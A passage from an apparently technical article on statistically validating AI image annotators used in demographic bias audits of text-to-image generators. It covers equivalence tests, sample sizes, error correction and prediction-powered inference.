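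The results of both tests also depend on the human raters. Weak raters make a model easier to accept, so Calderon and colleagues insist on reporting human agreement, and Omar and colleagues advise against running their test if alpha is below 0.2. Neither test can detect an error that people and the model share. When an audit counts perceived gender, a perception shared by people and the model is arguably correct by definition, but a shared misreading of the instructions would still distort the audit.

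### No significant difference does not mean equivalent

A common mistake is to conclude that two sets of labels are equivalent because a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose people label 10 of 20 images as women and the model labels 6 of the same 20 as women. A chi-squared test finds no significant difference (p = 0.20), even though the shares are 50% and 30%. The fewer images an auditor checks, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference between the model and people.

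*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* makes the mistake of treating a failure to find a difference between GPT-4o's labels and human labels as a positive result. GPT-4o and two people labelled 1,200 images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs, half from the original generator and half from a version meant to be less biased. The paper compares their labels for the nurses' gender, the firefighters' race and the CEOs' age, and its abstract describes GPT-4o's evaluation as "not significantly statistically distinct" from a human one.

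The paper's own results don't support this. GPT-4o differed significantly from the rater in five of the 12 comparisons. It agreed with one rater on the age of only 24% of the CEOs in the original generator's images. Age was hard for people too, since the two raters agreed with each other on just 50%.

The seven non-significant results are also weaker evidence than they look. The published totals and test statistics imply that, of 199 nurses from the less biased version, GPT-4o labelled 19 as women, the first rater 20 and the second 32. The difference between GPT-4o and the second rater was not significant in a chi-squared test (p = 0.07), but that test treats the two sets of labels as if they described different images. GPT-4o and the second rater labelled the same images and disagreed on 19 of them, 16 of which the rater labelled as women and GPT-4o as men. McNemar's test, which is designed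 for paired labels, gives p = 0.004. The first rater differed from the second in much the same way, so the two raters may have had different thresholds for labelling a nurse as a woman.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists. The auditor first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, then tests whether the data rule out a difference beyond it in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, and both must be significant. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

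| Nurses, less biased version | Extra women found by the rater | Chi-squared test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and first rater | 0.5 points | No significant difference | −1.7 to 2.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4o and second rater | 6.5 points | No significant difference | 3.0 to 10.1 | No |

The chi-squared test gives the same result for both comparisons, but the equivalence test gives different results. Even for the first comparison, the equivalence test shows only that the two shares are equivalent. GPT-4o and the first rater labelled seven images differently, and those differences nearly cancelled out in the totals.

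A one-sided test is enough to check a model's agreement with people, because higher agreement than expected is not a problem. This is called a non-inferiority test, and both annotator tests above are of this kind. A measured share of women can be too high or too low, so it needs both an upper and a lower limit.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) apply equivalence testing to agreement between raters. They replace each rater in turn with a language model and test whether the change in Krippendorff's alpha stays within a margin based on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. On film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with and without the model, and the model passed. On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was nearly the same, at 0.098 for people and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed because the results varied too much to rule out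 a difference larger than the margin.

Their test also has weaknesses. Omar and colleagues object that it would reject a model for making the labels more consistent. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues drew more random resamples, even though resampling the same labels adds no evidence. Human agreement on both tasks was also below the 0.2 minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend.

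### How many images each group needs

A group that makes up 5% of the images would appear about 7 times in a check of 140 images, the size of Contreras's. Even if the annotator labels all 7 correctly, its true error rate on the group could still be about 35%, because an annotator with that error rate would get all 7 right about 5% of the time (0.65⁷).

In general, if an annotator makes no errors on n randomly chosen members of a group, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

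1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Error rate to rule out | Images of the group, no errors | Images of the group, one error | Random images needed to expect the "no errors" number, if the group is 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 280 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 2% or more | 149 | 236 | 2,980 |

To check that the error rate is below 5% for every combination of seven racial groups and two genders, an auditor would need at least 59 images for each of the 14 combinations, or 826 in total. If the auditor draws images at random, the total depends on how rare the rarest combination is, and could be many thousands.

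These numbers apply to claims about how well the annotator recognises a group. A claim about the group's share of the images can need fewer human labels, because the auditor can estimate the annotator's error and correct for it.

### Correcting the measured share

The misclassification formula gives the measured share q from the true share p, the recall on the group (Se) and the recall on everyone else (Sp). Solving it for p gives

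p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

An annotator might correctly identify 40% of group B and correctly label 98% of everyone else as outside it. If it measures group B's share as 3.9%, the corrected share is (0.039 − 0.02)/0.38 = 5%. If it measures 21%, the corrected share is 50%.

Errors in the estimates of Se and Sp carry over into the corrected share, and dividing by a small number magnifies them. Suppose the auditor estimates Se and Sp from 500 random human-labeled images, 25 of which show group B, and the model labels another 10,000. The corrected share is then 5% plus or minus about 4.2 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 5% plus or minus 1.9 points, so the auditor would do better to ignore the model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the corrected figure is more precise than human labels alone, and gives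 a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in Se and Sp.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. People label a random sample of the images, the model labels all of them, and the auditor combines three figures:

corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share overall − model's share in the sample)

Fiedler gives this formula for PPI++, a refined version that chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The auditor ignores the model when λ = 0 and counts its figures in full when λ = 1.

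Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 images as showing women. In a random sample of 500 of those images, human raters label 34% as showing women and the model labels 29%. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 34 + (30 − 29) = 35%. The model's share is one point lower in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few women, so the auditor raises the human figure by one point. Equivalently, the model undercounted women by a net 5 points in the sample, so the auditor adds 5 points to its overall 30%.

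How much the model helps depends on how often it disagrees with human raters on individual images. For example, it might miss 30 of the 170 women in the sample and mislabel 5 men.

| Method | Share of women | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels on all 10,000 images, uncorrected | 30% | Misleading, because the error is one-sided |
| People's labels on 500 images | 34% | ± 4.2 points |
| Inverted misclassification formula | 35.2% | ± 2.9 points |
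| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 35% | ± 2.4 points |

People would have to label about 1,450 images to reach the same precision without the model. At five seconds an image, three raters would need about two hours in total to label the 500 images and 42 hours to label all 10,000. A worse model would widen the margin of error, but the estimate would still be right on average as long as the 500 images were a random sample. The auditor can therefore use the model's labels without first proving that it can replace people.

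The correction works for averages over many images but can't repair individual labels. It also doesn't directly fix a score that averages absolute differences over prompts. With 100 prompts, 500 human labels provide only five per prompt. That is far too few to correct each prompt separately, and random errors would inflate the score. The auditor could report corrected shares for larger sets of prompts, such as all technical jobs, or pay for more human labels.

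### Finding enough people from rare groups

Random samples contain few members of rare groups, so an auditor may want to use the model's labels to find more of them. The annotator in the earlier example correctly labels 40% of group B and 98% of everyone else. If 500 of 10,000 images show group B, it labels 390 images as B, of which 200 are correct. The other 300 images of group B are among the 9,610 it labels A.

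A random 500 images would include about 25 people from group B. If people instead check 250 images labelled B and 250 labelled A, they will find about 128 members of group B in the first set and 8 in the second. The larger number helps them check how the annotator labels the age or gender of people in group B. But the annotator had already labelled 128 of those 136 people as B, so calculating its recall directly from this sample would give 94% instead of 40%.

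The auditor can fix this by weighting each set by the number of images it represents. The 128 represent about 200 people and the 8 represent about 300, which brings the recall back to 40% and the group's share to 5%. The weighted figures are still imprecise because they depend heavily on those 8 images. Checking more of the images labelled A would help. Adding a second annotator that makes different mistakes would also help. People would then check every image that either annotator labels B and a random sample of the rest.

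Lee and colleagues suggest a related approach for the inverted formula. The auditor starts with a pilot of about ten human-labelled examples of each type, estimates both error rates, and then collects more examples of whichever type contributes more to the uncertainty. This gives a narrower interval for the same number of labels, but the auditor needs a way to find examples of each type that doesn't favour the easy ones.

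### Sending abstentions to people

People can also label the images that the model can't. In the earlier example of a balanced generator that looked 60% male, the error came entirely from the 25 images out of 100 on which the model abstained. If people label those 25, the count returns to 50 men and 50 women, and they do only a quarter of the work of labelling everything. *BiasIG* instead discards images when its annotator repeatedly returns "unknown", which would leave the 60% uncorrected.

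People won't be able to label every image either. If they also answer "can't tell", the auditor should report those images as a separate category, and can calculate how the result would change if they all showed men or all showed women.

This division of work misses the errors a model makes with high confidence, because people never see those images. Sending people only the images on which two models disagree also misses the errors that both models make. The auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of the images the model labeled, and use it to correct that part of the count. But a very cautious model saves little work. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, CLIP-Prob kept only 19% of the clear images, so people would have had to label most of the rest.

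### When to check again

If the automated annotator changes, through a new model, a reworded prompt or different answer options, the auditor can run the new version on images that people have already labelled, which costs almost nothing. The auditor should keep some labelled images out of any tuning, because a prompt adjusted until it does well on one set may do worse on others.

A new generator costs more to check because people have to label new images. Lee and colleagues show that the inverted formula stays valid when only the mix of groups changes. Suppose a new generator draws 50% women instead of the 35% in the earlier example, and the annotator's error rates stay the same. The annotator would measure about 42%. Adding the old correction of 5 points would give 47%, while the inverted formula would give the correct 50%.

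But error rates often change, as in the earlier example of an update that made faces clearer. Recall on women rose from 60% to 95%, so the measured share of 28.5% was close to the true 30%. Correcting it with the old recall would give 28.5/0.6 = 47.5%, increasing the error from 1.5 points to 17.5.

Fiedler found that reusing one set of error rates for two models can make a comparison worse than no correction. This happened in simulations where Se + Sp − 1 differed by 0.3 between the models. On biology questions, the figure for one automated judge was 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. The correction divides by this figure, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies an error more than tenfold. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, but that requires most of the labels that sharing was meant to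 save.

Even a change in the generator's settings can call for a new check against human labels. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the people a generator depicts can change with its guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. A method that reduces bias at one setting may not do so at another. Auditors who compare settings should therefore have people label a new random sample at each one, with enough images of the smallest group to support the audit's claims about that group.
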